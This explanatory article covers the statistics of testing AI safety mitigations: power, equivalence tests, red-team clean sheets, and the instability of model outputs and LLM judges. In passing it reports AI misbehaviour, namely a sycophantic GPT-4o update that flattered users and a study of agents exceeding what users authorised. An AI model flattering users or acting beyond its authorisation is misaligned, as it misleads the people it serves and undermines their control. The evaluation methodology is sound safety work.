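# How many times a deployed AI system should be tested before a safety mitigation is judged to have failed

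## What does it mean to say that a mitigation failed?

A safety mitigation is a change that a developer makes to an AI system to reduce some harm from it. It may be a filter that blocks certain replies, a retrained model, a warning to users or a limit on how much one account can do. Developers often add mitigations to products that people already use, and then have to find out whether the harm went down. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives two reasons why checks before release are not enough to establish this. Most of those checks take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use, and an AI system may behave differently when given the same input twice.

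Eventually a test on the running product will show no improvement, and the developer will have to decide whether to withdraw the mitigation, repair it or test again. People say "the mitigation failed" both when the mitigation is useless and when the test was too small to show whether it works.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 of every 1,000 conversations, and its developer builds a filter that screens replies before users see them. The filter also blocks some harmless replies and slows every conversation a little, so the developer decides it is worth keeping only if it cuts harmful replies by at least 30%. Over a million conversations, that means 700 harmful replies or fewer, instead of 1,000. The 30% is the smallest worthwhile effect, the smallest reduction in harm that would justify keeping the mitigation. The developer has to set this threshold before testing, because someone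 who picks it after seeing the results can make almost any filter pass or fail.

Real harms can be even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency, and only some of those messages would get a bad reply.

### The effect of a mitigation

The effect of a mitigation is the difference in harm between the system without it and with it. H₀ is the share of conversations that contain a harmful reply when the filter is off, and H₁ is the share when it is on. The absolute effect is H₀ − H₁ and the relative effect is (H₀ − H₁)/H₀. A filter that just reaches the developer's threshold has an absolute effect of 0.0010 − 0.0007 = 0.0003 and a relative effect of 30%.

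*Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2022) defines the effect of any product change in much the same way, as the average outcome if everyone received the change minus the average if no one did. Nobody can observe both, since a user gets one version at a time, so experimenters estimate the effect by comparing two groups. Practitioners often report the effect as a percentage because that is easier to interpret and steadier over the course of an experiment. But a percentage can make a mitigation look more useful than it is. If harmful replies fall from 1 in 1,000 conversations to 1 in 5,000 for some unrelated reason, a mitigation that cuts them by 30% goes from preventing 300 per million conversations to preventing 60.

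A low rate of harm with the filter on is not enough to show that the filter had an effect, because the model may lack the dangerous ability anyway. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In its tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but it also answered only 45% of related chemistry questions correctly, against 70–75% for OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. A test of the finished product alone cannot distinguish the effect of the safeguards from the model's lack of knowledge.

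Whether a mitigation seems to have failed also depends on what it is compared with. Clinicians who rated difficult mental-health conversations for OpenAI found 39% fewer undesired replies from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated that the update reduced undesired replies in live traffic by 65% compared with the version of GPT-5 it released in August 2025. Both figures can be right, because they use different baselines and cover different conversations.

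A mitigation's effect has to be stated for particular users, a particular version of the system and a particular period. A single good run can support the claim that a filter did not work in March, which covers only that month's users, the model then in service and the tricks attackers were then trying. To claim that the filter does not work in general, the developer also needs some reason to think that March was typical, because that claim covers every month in which the filter might be left on. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (National Academies, 2019) uses the term "generalizability" for how far a result applies in contexts or populations other than the original one.

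### Three kinds of negative result

A run is one complete evaluation at one date or over one short period. It covers only some of the possible conversations, so its estimate will differ from the true effect by some amount. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that shows how large this error could plausibly be. The analyst computes it by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated runs, usually 95%. More data make the interval narrower.

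A negative result is a run that does not show the hoped-for reduction in harm. Its meaning depends on where its interval lies relative to no change and to the smallest worthwhile effect. Here are three invented runs of the chatbot filter, with brackets for the interval and an "o" for the estimate.

```
              less harm   30% cut       no change          more harm
Inconclusive          [------|--------o-----|------------------]
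Excluding                    |     [------o-|-----]
Reversed                     |              |    [-------o--------]
```

The inconclusive run gives an estimated 12% cut in harm, with an interval from a 44% cut to a 38% rise. A filter that cuts harm by well over the developer's threshold could have produced this result, and so could one that increases harm. The excluding run has an interval from an 18% cut to a 12% rise. That filter may reduce or increase harm a little, but the data rule out a 30% cut at the chosen confidence level. In the reversed run, harm rose by between 10% and 44%, which might happen if blocked users rephrase their requests until something worse gets through. Only the excluding and reversed runs are evidence that the filter failed, and that evidence applies only to the users, version and dates of the test.

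An excluding result does not require an effect of zero. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) recommends testing whether the data can reject every effect large enough to matter. His textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example. Researchers tire out 15 people by having them carry heavy boxes, leave another 15 alone, and find that the groups' moods differ by 0.32 points on a rating scale. They consider any difference under half a point too small to matter. The 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so a difference that matters is still possible and the data are inconclusive. With 200 people in each group and the same observed difference, the interval narrows to between −0.50 and −0.14, which shows a real difference that is too small to matter. Similarly, a filter that truly cuts harm by 10% works, but not well enough to be worth keeping by the developer's own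 standard.

If the interval for the filter's effect runs from a 5% to a 45% cut in harm, the test shows that the filter reduces harm, but not whether it reduces it enough. It would be wrong to call that result negative, though more data may still be needed.

Medical researchers have long confused inconclusive results with results that exclude a worthwhile effect. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling trials "negative" when they merely lacked a statistically significant difference, because readers take the word to mean that no difference exists. Alderson (2004) made the same complaint nine years later in an editorial of the same title. In *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland (2004) discuss a trial of adenoid removal in children with ear infections. The investigators concluded that the operation is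 not effective, but the confidence interval was compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in risk. They had been looking for a 25% reduction, so someone who cared only about an absolute reduction of that size could say the trial excluded it, while a parent who would gladly accept 18% would call the result inconclusive. The smallest worthwhile effect needs careful thought beforehand because the label depends on it.

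### False alarms, misses and power

A run gives a false positive if it shows a reduction when the mitigation achieves none, and a false negative if it fails to show a real reduction. Power is the chance that a run detects a real effect of a stated size. Larsen and colleagues use 80% power in their worked example, and a run with that power still misses an effect of the stated size one time in five. Because power depends on the size of the effect, the same test of the chatbot filter might detect a 60% cut almost every time but a 30% cut less than half the time.

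Published studies can have very low statistical power. Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although the reported sample size calculation called for 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of reaching significance if the difference its investigators cared about was real. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, even though the confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

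The same note illustrates the harm such readings can do. Of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, only five found a statistically significant benefit, but taken together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Anyone who treated each non-significant result as a failure would have counted 19 failures, and doctors did take a long time to recognise the treatment's value.

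### When a null result is good news

People who test AI systems for danger often use "null result" in nearly the opposite sense. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* describes red-teaming as probing a system for adversarial or malicious use. If the testers find no harm, that is good news about the system. For example, Bowen and colleagues quote Meta as saying that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in the abilities of malicious actors from its Llama 3.1 model. A negative result about a mitigation is bad or at least disappointing news, because there was harm to reduce and the run did not show a reduction.

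The caution about small tests applies to both. Bowen and colleagues object that Meta's statement is vague. Without the size of the search or an interval, a reader cannot tell whether Meta found nothing after a thorough search or barely looked.

### Two kinds of run

Evaluators can test the filter by sending a fixed set of prompts to the chatbot with the filter on and then off, and counting the harmful replies each time. They can fill the set with hard cases, so that a harm that appears once in 1,000 live conversations appears in half of the test replies. This method costs little and exposes no users to harmful replies, but the prompts are only a selection of possible requests. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates performance on the exact questions in a test set from performance on the wider population of similar questions, and an estimate for the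 wider population needs a wider interval. A run could therefore be excluding for the 500 prompts in the set but inconclusive for the requests they represent.

The other way is a randomised experiment on live users. The developer randomly assigns some users to receive the filter and others to a holdback group that does not. Apart from chance, the two groups differ only in the filter, so the difference in harm estimates the filter's effect on those users in that period. This holds as long as one user's outcome does not depend on which group other users are in, an assumption that Larsen and colleagues call reasonable in many settings but not all. Live experiments are harder when harm is rare. If 1 reply in 1,000 is harmful and an automatic detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it raises about ten false alarms for every harmful reply.

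OpenAI measured its mental-health update on fixed test sets and in live traffic. The test-set reductions in the table are calculated from the company's compliance scores.

| Area | Failing replies on the test set, before and after | Reduction on the test set | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
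| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The test sets showed a larger reduction than the live figures in two areas and a slightly smaller one in the third, so the live reduction cannot be estimated by simply scaling down the test-set result. OpenAI warns that error rates on these deliberately difficult sets do not represent average traffic. Its live figures compare versions of the model, and the company describes no randomised holdback, so a change in who was using ChatGPT, or how, could account for part of the reduction.

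Both methods can also miss harms they do not measure. In 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* reports that the fixed tests had generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. User approval is a poor measure of sycophancy because sycophancy consists partly in pleasing users.

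### When two runs disagree

Suppose the March run of the filter is negative and a run in April shows a 40% cut. One possible explanation is non-reproducibility, meaning that the result differs although nothing relevant changed. Chance alone can cause this, since each run draws different conversations and language models add variation of their own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, reports that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

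The other possibility is drift, a change over time in the system, its users, its attackers or the measuring instrument. The same guide warns that a provider may change how it serves a model in ways that are hard to detect from overall scores. An evaluator cannot tell drift from chance using only the two results, but the right response depends on which it is. Pooling March and April gives a better estimate than either month alone if nothing changed, but the pooled figure may not describe either month accurately if something did.

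Replication is a deliberate new run that collects new data to answer the same question. The National Academies distinguish it from computational reproducibility, which means getting consistent results from the same data and code, and note that scientific fields use the two words differently. Rerunning the analysis on the chatbot's March logs checks the arithmetic but adds no information about the filter. Sending the same prompts again in April produces new replies but no new prompts, so the results are better evidence about those prompts than about users' requests in general. A new live experiment is the fullest form of replication because it includes new users and new conversations. It also measures the effect in April, so its result can differ from March's without either being wrong.

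## How much does one negative result prove?

A negative result counts heavily against a mitigation only if the test would probably have detected a worthwhile effect. When the harm is rare, detecting such an effect requires a very large number of conversations.

### How many conversations a run needs

The chatbot's developer wants to detect a fall from 1 harmful reply per 1,000 conversations to 0.7. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a rule of thumb for the size of each group:

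n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference the run should detect, and σ² is the variance of the outcome, a measure of how much it differs from one conversation to the next. The rule gives 80% power at the 5% significance level. A result is significant at that level if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, if the mitigation has no effect.

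The 16 is derived from the standard error of the difference between two groups of size n. This is the typical size of the difference's random error, and it equals σ√(2/n). An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true difference, δ, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For at least 80% of them to be significant, δ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for the smallest such n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7σ²/δ², and Kohavi and colleagues round the 15.7 up to 16.

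For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). At 1 harmful reply in 1,000, the variance is 0.000999 and δ is 0.0003, so the rule gives about 178,000 conversations per group. This is more than needed, because harm varies less in the filtered group. Using each group's own variance and no rounding gives about 148,000. Both figures treat conversations as independent, so a developer whose users each have many conversations needs more.

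A run with 10,000 conversations per group would produce, on average, 10 harmful replies without the filter and 7 with it. If there are 17 in total, the split must be at least 13 to 4 to be significant. The power is about 11%, so the run would miss a filter that exactly meets the developer's threshold roughly nine times in ten. It would miss a filter that halves harm about three times in four. About 40,000 conversations per group might produce the inconclusive run drawn in the previous section, and the excluding run would take more than 300,000.

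Detecting an effect half as large requires a sample four times as large. Rarer harm also requires a larger sample. If 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, detecting the same 30% cut takes about 1.8 million conversations per group under the rule. On a test set so difficult that half the replies are harmful, it takes only about 178 replies per group, which is much of the reason such sets are appealing.

### From power to belief

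Bayes' rule uses the power of a run to update the probability that the filter works. The odds that the filter works after the run equal the odds before the run, multiplied by the probability of the result if the filter works and divided by the probability of the same result if the filter does nothing.

Suppose the developer initially thinks a filter is equally likely to cut harm by 30% or to do nothing. In a test with 80% power, a working filter gives a non-significant result 20% of the time and a useless one 95% of the time. One non-significant result therefore multiplies the odds that the filter works by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. A second, independent non-significant result lowers it to 4%.

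Runs with low power provide much less evidence. At 30% power, one non-significant run leaves a 42% chance that the mitigation works, and three leave a 29% chance. It would take about ten such runs to provide as much evidence as two at 80% power. The run of 10,000 conversations per group leaves a 48% chance, so the developer has learned almost nothing from it.

How much a negative result proves also depends on how likely the filter was to work before the test. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of how often product changes succeed when companies test them: 33% at Microsoft, 15% at Bing and 8% in Airbnb's search team. Those changes aimed at business goals, so the figures are only a loose guide to safety filters, but they are a reason not to assume that a sensible idea will work. But a filter that has already done well on a fixed set of prompts might have a better than even chance.

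| Non-significant runs | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 80% power | 2% | 17% | 46% |
| Two at 80% power | 0.5% | 4% | 15% |
| One at 30% power | 8% | 42% | 75% |
| Three at 30% power | 4% | 29% | 62% |

A developer with good reason to be 80% confident in the filter should therefore still give it almost a 50% chance of working after one well-powered negative run. That is a reason to run the test again, and a second such result would leave little reason to believe the filter works.

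These calculations compare only two possibilities, a 30% cut and no effect. A filter that cuts harm by 10% would also usually produce negative results, but the table gives that possibility no probability. The multiplication also requires errors to be independent, and they would not be if several runs used the same broken harm detector.

### Pooling weak runs

It can be misleading to count three non-significant runs as three votes against the filter. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* describes the traditional form of this method, which scores each study +1 for a significant result in the predicted direction, 0 for a non-significant result, and −1 for a significant result in the opposite direction. The category with the most studies determines the conclusion.

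A developer who repeats an underpowered test and goes with the majority result becomes more likely to discard a working filter as runs accumulate. If the filter cuts harm by 30% and each run has 30% power, a majority of three runs will be non-significant 78% of the time. With nine runs, the figure is 90%.

Pooling the data avoids this problem. Suppose each of three runs covers 39,000 conversations per group, which gives about 30% power, and each finds 39 harmful replies without the filter and 27 with it. Each run has a p-value of about 0.14, so none is significant and the vote against the filter is unanimous. Together, the runs contain 117 harmful replies without the filter and 81 with it, a 31% cut with a p-value of about 0.01 and a 95% interval of 8% to 48%. The combined data show that the filter reduces harm, though perhaps not by enough.

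*On the benefits of systematic reviews for wildlife parasitology* advises against vote counting altogether, because it ignores the size of each effect and treats every study as equally reliable. A milder form counts the direction of each estimate, regardless of significance. *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies to sustain chronic* disease prevention programmes used this form, following guidance from Cochrane, the medical-review organisation. This method would have got the direction right in the filter example, but it doesn't estimate how much harm the filter prevents.

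Pooling is just as useful when the effect is tiny. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2025) retested a published claim that rounding the corners of website buttons raises the click rate by 55%. The original experiment had 919 visits, but detecting even a 2% rise would have taken over 520,000 users per group. The three new experiments covered more than 7 million users and found rises of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them statistically significant. The pooled estimate was 0.21% with a p-value of 0.08, which implies a 95% confidence interval with an upper limit of about 0.45%. Two of the experiments were designed to detect a 2% rise and the third a 0.5% rise. The pooled result rules out both, which is more informative than three separate results of "not significant".

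As with the March and April runs, pooling works only if the filter's effect did not change in between.

### Showing that a worthwhile effect is absent

The mistake that Altman and Bland criticised is still common. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* examined 278 claims based on non-significant results in article abstracts and found that 174 (63%) were claims of no effect.

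Repeating the test does not correct the mistake. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated published laboratory experiments, counted a null result as successfully replicated if both the original and the repeat were non-significant. By that standard, 11 of 15 succeeded. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, object that anyone can meet the standard by making the repeat small enough. When they required both studies to exclude effects beyond a margin they considered generous, only 4 of the 15 passed. A developer who wants to remove an inconvenient filter and can choose the sample size could likewise run too few tests to detect the filter's effect.

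Pawel and colleagues used an equivalence test, which Lakens recommends for rejecting every effect large enough to matter. It usually consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of a range of negligible effects, and both must succeed. At the 5% level, they both succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the range. The developer deciding whether to drop the filter needs only one of these tests, to rule out a cut of 30% or more.

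Suppose a run with 150,000 conversations per group finds 150 harmful replies without the filter and 145 with it. The filter seems to have prevented 5 harmful replies, with a 90% interval from 23 extra to 33 prevented. A 30% cut would have prevented 45, which is outside that interval, so the result excludes a cut that large.

If the filter does nothing, a run needs about 137,000 conversations per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a cut of 0.3 harmful replies per 1,000 conversations in this way. If the filter cuts harmful replies by 15%, the run needs about 508,000 per group, because the true effect is half as far from the 0.3 threshold.

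A likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence rather than giving a pass or fail. It divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. If the filter does nothing, about half of the harmful replies should come from the filtered group. If it cuts harm by 30%, only about 41% should. In the run, 145 of the 295 harmful replies (49%) came from that group, a result about 44 times as probable if the filter does nothing as if it cuts harm by 30%. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025), a guide for biologists, cites a convention that treats a ratio of 8 as moderately strong evidence and 32 as strong.

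Starting from even odds, a ratio of 44 leaves about a 2% chance that the filter achieves the 30% cut. The chance was 17% when all we knew was that a run with 80% power was non-significant, because "non-significant" covers very different results. If the same run had found 150 harmful replies without the filter and 118 with it, the p-value would have been 0.051, which is also non-significant. But those counts are about four times as probable under a 30% cut as under no effect, so they would raise the chance that the filter achieves the cut to about 81%. Once the data are in, the developer should therefore judge the filter by the counts rather than by whether the result was significant.

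A Bayes factor extends the likelihood ratio by averaging over a range of effects that the mitigation might plausibly have, and the choice of range can change the answer a lot. Suppose the possible effects in the 150-to-145 run follow a bell curve centred on no change, with a standard deviation about the size of a 30% cut. The formula that Pawel and colleagues recommend then gives a Bayes factor of only about 3 in favour of no effect, down from 44. It drops because the curve includes many effects too small for the run to distinguish from zero. Halsey gives 3 as the conventional level for moderate evidence and 10 for strong. Only 1 of the 15 cancer-biology pairs had a factor above 3 in both studies.

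The Bayes factor, as Pawel and colleagues use it, tests whether the effect is exactly zero, while the equivalence test checks whether it is too small to matter. In one of their large studies, the data contradicted an effect of exactly zero but were consistent with a negligible one. The equivalence test is closer to what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to keep a filter. A developer who uses a Bayes factor has to fix both the threshold and the range of plausible effects before seeing the results.

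### Why power computed afterwards misleads

After a negative result, people often calculate the run's power by assuming the true effect equals the observed one. Statisticians call this observed power or post-hoc power. Kohavi and colleagues (2022) show that it depends only on the p-value and the significance level. A p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value gives less. Every non-significant run therefore has low observed power, so a team attached to its filter can always say the test was too small.

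The run of 150,000 conversations per group had 80% power to detect a 30% cut, and its results excluded a cut of that size. Yet its observed power, which is calculated from the effect it measured, is about 5%.

Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, illustrates the problem with two medical results. Both are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event occurs in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. The first is 0.86 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, which is inconclusive. The second is 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, which all but rules out any difference worth caring about. Both have a p-value of 0.71 and an observed power of 7%, so observed power cannot distinguish them.

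Observed power can also make a bad experiment look good. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a web-page test in which 12 of 75 visitors responded to a new design, against 3 of 82 for the old one. The website that published the test reported a 337% improvement and an observed power of 97%. Kohavi and colleagues put the test's power to detect a more believable 10% improvement at about 3%.

The relevant power is the probability of detecting the smallest worthwhile effect, calculated before the run. After the run, the confidence interval is a better guide to which effect sizes the run ruled out.

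### What a clean sheet proves

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a red-team test proves when it finds no harmful output, a result called a clean sheet. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its mathematics is elementary and easy to check.

Kaur compares an elevated harm rate, p₁, with an acceptable rate, p₀, set at half of p₁. If each of n prompts is an independent trial, the likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is

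[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A likelihood ratio below 1 favours the acceptable rate. For exactly one harmful output, the ratio is (p₁/p₀) × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹. The table gives likelihood ratios calculated from Kaur's results for 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Elevated rate | Acceptable rate | Harmful outputs expected at the elevated rate | Ratio for a clean sheet | Ratio for one harmful output |
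|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5.2 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 2.6 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.052 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.0052 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

One harmful output among 520 prompts can be evidence of safety. Testers would expect about five harmful outputs if the true rate were 1%, and two or three if it were 0.5%. Seeing exactly one is about seven times as probable at 0.5% as at 1%. An evaluator who initially considered the two rates equally likely should now put the probability of the 1% rate at about 13%.

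For rare harms the pattern reverses. A clean sheet hardly moves the odds when nobody expected a harmful output from 520 prompts anyway, while a single harmful output nearly doubles the odds of the elevated rate. The two observations carry equal weight, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is about

ln(p₁/p₀) / [2n(1 − p₀/p₁)]

With 520 prompts and a halved rate, finding no harmful outputs and finding exactly one are equally strong evidence when the rate is about 0.13%, or 1 in 750. Above that rate, finding none is the stronger evidence. At about twice that rate, finding one favours neither hypothesis, and at higher rates it favours the safer one. With 100,000 prompts, the rate at which the two results are equally strong falls to about 0.0007%, so finding no harmful outputs in a larger test is meaningful for rarer harms.

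A test that finds no harmful responses can be strong evidence, but that result is unlikely even for some acceptable systems. If a system with a harm rate of 0.5% is considered acceptable, it will still get through 520 prompts without a harmful response only about 7% of the time. Testing with 520 prompts is also a poor way to compare a system before and after a mitigation. Kaur estimates that it has 22.6% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, and that 80% power would require about 4,670 prompts per group.

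This reasoning assumes that the prompts are independent, but prompt sets often contain many variations on the same request. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The prompts may also differ from what users and attackers send, in which case even a very large test with no failures can't establish an upper bound on harm in live use.

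A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur uses invented rates to describe an expert red-team campaign that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign reduces the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts with no harmful responses, at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeded 90% of the time against safe systems, a failed campaign would provide no evidence either way. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert tries, because each attempt builds on the last.

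### Rate claims and existence claims

Everything so far concerns claims about rates, such as "the filter cuts harmful replies by 30%". A single harmful reply does not contradict that claim, because a filter that just meets the developer's threshold still lets through 700 per million conversations. A screenshot of one such reply is therefore almost no evidence of whether the filter works.

An existence claim is a claim that something cannot happen at all, such as "nobody can get this chatbot to give working instructions for a nerve agent". One counterexample is enough to refute it, provided someone obtains the output again and checks it to rule out a grading or recording error. If such a finding would be a false alarm 1% of the time, Kaur's formula gives a likelihood ratio of 100 against the claim. Failed attempts to produce a very rare output barely support the claim, because they would be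 almost as common if the output were possible.

Kaur warns against comparing how strongly a clean test record bears on the rate of harm with how strongly a counterexample bears on whether the harm occurs at all. This comparison can make the counterexample look about eighteen times as strong, but the two numbers measure evidence about different claims.

The developer therefore has to say which kind of claim the filter is meant to support. If even one person extracts the nerve-agent instructions, the claim that nobody can do so is false. The filter may still stop most attempts, but the developer needs to run enough tests to estimate how often it does before judging whether it is worth keeping.

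## Why does the same test of the same product give different answers?

Suppose the developer repeats the March test of the chatbot filter a week later, with the same prompts, model name and settings, and gets a different number of harmful replies. The difference may come from noise in the replies and their grading, or from drift in the product itself. A larger test reduces only the noise.

### Random replies and shared servers

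A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. At temperature zero the model should always take the most probable token.

Replies can still vary at that setting because computers round numbers during arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the order of the sums can depend on the batch. This usually has no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen. The rest of the reply may then differ too, because every token depends on the ones before it.

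In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured how much a model's wording varies when nobody changes anything. Nicholson sent 125 everyday prompts, such as requests for a plot summary or gardening advice, 20 or 30 times each to both GPT-4o mini, which runs on OpenAI's servers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which ran on a single local processor. Nicholson then divided the number of distinct answers to each prompt by the number of runs.

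At temperature zero, the number of different answers divided by the number of runs averaged 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama. Over 20 or 30 runs, that is roughly five to seven different answers per prompt for GPT-4o mini and two or three for Llama. A model that always repeated itself would score 0.05 over 20 runs and 0.03 over 30. Small changes to the wording of the prompts raised the fractions to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer from either model.

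These figures only concern wording, and two differently worded answers may be equally safe. Nicholson also excluded runs in which the model refused, so the study can't show whether a model refused a request on one run and complied on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured that directly and found that decisions to refuse or comply flipped 7.8% of the time at temperature zero and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1.0. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts.

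Changes in individual results between runs mostly cancel out in an average over many prompts. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, used 648 tasks to test how often AI agents exceed what a user has authorised. For each of the 13 models, the overall rate varied between runs with a standard deviation below 2 percentage points. This does not show that the agents behaved consistently on individual tasks, because the rate over 648 tasks would still have a standard deviation of just under 2 points if every outcome were a fair coin toss.

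### Judges that disagree with themselves

Evaluators rarely have time to read thousands of replies, so they often use a second language model as a judge. The judge labels each reply as harmful or harmless, or picks the better of two, and its verdicts also vary.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judge models compare pairs of answers at temperature zero and repeated every judgement ten times. The main judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, flipped about 5% of its verdicts. The other judges' rates ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's flips were concentrated in close calls, and on comparisons where it flipped at least once, it flipped about 40% of the time. Its overall ranking was much steadier, with the same models at the top in all ten reruns. For the two Claude Sonnet judges, the set of models in the top three or top five changed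 between about half of the pairs of reruns.

Switching judges can change the results more than rerunning the same judge. In Ayyagari's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at temperature 1.0 but with each other only 76% of the time. Ayyagari also checked 15 expected head-to-head results, such as a newer model beating an older one. Twelve held in every rerun of the Gemini judge, but only eight held for every judge that assessed them. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that how much judges disagree depends on the safety criterion, so the problem may vary with the kind of harm.

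A judge can also be consistently wrong, so repeatability alone is a poor basis for choosing one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 15 judges, and the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between repeated runs. But on one of the two question sets, it changed its verdict on 37% of items when the order of the two answers was swapped. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less repeatable but changed its verdict on only 2%.

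Judging errors can hide a filter's effect almost completely when harm is rare. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of harmful replies as harmless and 5% of harmless replies as harmful. On a difficult test set, the filter cuts harmful replies from 50% to 35%, and the measured rate falls from 50% to 36.5%. The 30% cut looks like 27%, a tolerable error. On live traffic, the true rate falls from 0.10% to 0.07%, but the measured rate falls from 5.09% to 5.06%, so the same 30% cut looks like about 0.5%. Real judges should do better than this on live traffic, because their verdicts vary mostly on close calls and most conversations are clearly harmless. Still, the developer needs to know how often the judge wrongly flags ordinary conversations before concluding that the filter had no effect.

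### More runs or more prompts?

When a result looks noisy, the easiest remedy is to send the same prompts again. How much this helps depends on the source of the noise. Let B be the variance between prompts, meaning how much the underlying harm rate differs from one prompt to another. Let W be the average variance within a prompt, meaning how much the outcome differs when the evaluator repeats the same prompt. If the evaluator sends each of m prompts r times, the variance of the average harm rate is

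Var = B/m + W/(mr)

Running one prompt r times reduces the noise within it, so the average result for a randomly chosen prompt has a variance of B + W/r, where B is the variance between prompts and W is the average variance between runs of the same prompt. Averaging over m independent prompts divides this by m, giving B/m + W/(mr). Reruns shrink only the second term, so they can't remove the variance that comes from testing too few prompts.

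This example uses B = 0.04 and W = 0.05. For a yes-or-no outcome, the two add up to p(1 − p), so these values fit a test set on which 10% of replies are harmful. The standard error is the square root of the variance.

| Prompts | Runs of each prompt | Total replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0 points |
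| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.95 points |

Collecting 900 more replies reduces the standard error by less than a third if they are nine more for each of the 100 prompts, and by more than two-thirds if each one answers a new prompt.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example in which the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, which makes W twice as large as B. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The paper also warns against treating repeated answers to the same prompt as independent. An analyst who treats ten replies to each of 100 prompts as 1,000 independent observations will report a standard error of 0.95 points when the correct figure is 2.1, and may then call a result excluding when it is inconclusive.

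If the developer cares only about those 100 prompts, not the wider range of requests they represent, B drops out and ten runs give a standard error of 0.7 points. This might be reasonable for a list of specific attacks that the filter has to stop.

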